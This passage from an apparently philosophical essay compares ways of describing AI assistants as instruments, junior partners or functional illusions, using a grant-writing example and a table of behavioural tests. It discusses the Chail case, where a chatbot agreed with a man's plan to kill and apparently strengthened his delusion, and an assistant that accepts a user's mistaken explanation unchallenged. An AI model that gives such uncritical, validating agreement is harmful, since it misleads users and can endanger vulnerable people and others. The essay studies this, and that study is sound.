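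People with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler suggests that the chatbot's confirmation may help to explain why Chail did. She presents this as speculation, and one case can't establish it. Chail was already seriously ill, and nobody knows what he would have done if he had written his plan in a paper diary instead.

No single description explains the whole case. Tool use and extended thinking can explain how the plan became more detailed, but not why the chatbot's approval mattered to him, because a tool such as a notebook doesn't offer a second opinion. The relationship may have begun as make-believe, but he was no longer just pretending when he took a crossbow to Windsor. A partner that is silent about the user's goals fits the chatbot's failure to question the planned killing, but doesn't explain why its agreement would make him more confident.

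Yao's functional illusion explains this best if we extend it from plans to beliefs. Chail apparently took the chatbot's agreement as independent support, but it was no evidence that he was right, because the chatbot had nothing to go on except what he had told it. We also need Denis's point, because the chatbot could strengthen Chail's delusion only by really responding to him. Denis also warns that a chatbot that keeps agreeing can reinforce a person's false picture of herself.

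Something much milder could happen to the biologist. Suppose she believes that one hostile reviewer caused her last application to fail, and states this to the assistant as fact. The assistant plans around the reviewer, and after a week neither of them questions her explanation. It could even be genuine common ground, since common ground can contain mistakes. But she would be wrong to treat the assistant's acceptance as a second opinion. She could check by starting a new conversation, pasting in the reviews without her explanation and asking why the application failed.

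### Where the descriptions disagree

Some of these descriptions can be true together. Yao classifies individual steps in an interaction, not whole incidents, and we can do the same with the grant application. The assistant may be an instrument when it formats references and something closer to a junior partner when it reworks the timetable. But some of the descriptions also predict different behaviour from the assistant or its user:

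| Disagreement | Test | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument or junior partner? | The biologist mentions that a colleague will now do the fieldwork, but doesn't ask for any changes | An instrument carries on with its last instruction; a junior partner changes the staff costs or asks about them |
| Make-believe or illusion? | A colleague reminds her that the assistant can't answer for its figures | If she was pretending, she carries on as before; if she was under an illusion, she starts checking them |
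| Consulted or part of her thinking? | With her earlier consent, a colleague secretly changes one figure in the assistant's summary | If she is consulting it, she is likely to check the figure; if it is part of her thinking, she uses the figure as if she had remembered it |

These tests would give evidence but not proof, since Köhler could say that a well-designed instrument would also update the staff costs. However, if his instruments can detect changes in someone's plans and adjust their own work to fit, his disagreement with Strasser and Schwitzgebel is about little more than terminology.

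The difference between "quasi-social" and "functional illusion" is also partly a matter of wording. Both phrases describe an assistant that does only some of what a partner does, but they differ in whether they emphasise what it does or what it lacks. The only substantive difference is whether the user is making a mistake, which depends on what she believes about the assistant. Mallory and Denis could agree about every message and its effects on the biologist and still disagree about whether the assistant's words have a literal meaning. That disagreement matters to a theory of language, but no test of the assistant's behaviour would settle it.

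The choice of description could also affect who pays when something goes wrong. Köhler and Yao look for the people responsible, such as users and developers. Strasser and Wilby would give the machine a share of moral responsibility within a limited domain, and suggest studying whether liability insurance could help it meet that responsibility. If the assistant ordered the wrong sequencing, its insurance might pay the £9,000. But a person or a company would still have to pay for the policy.
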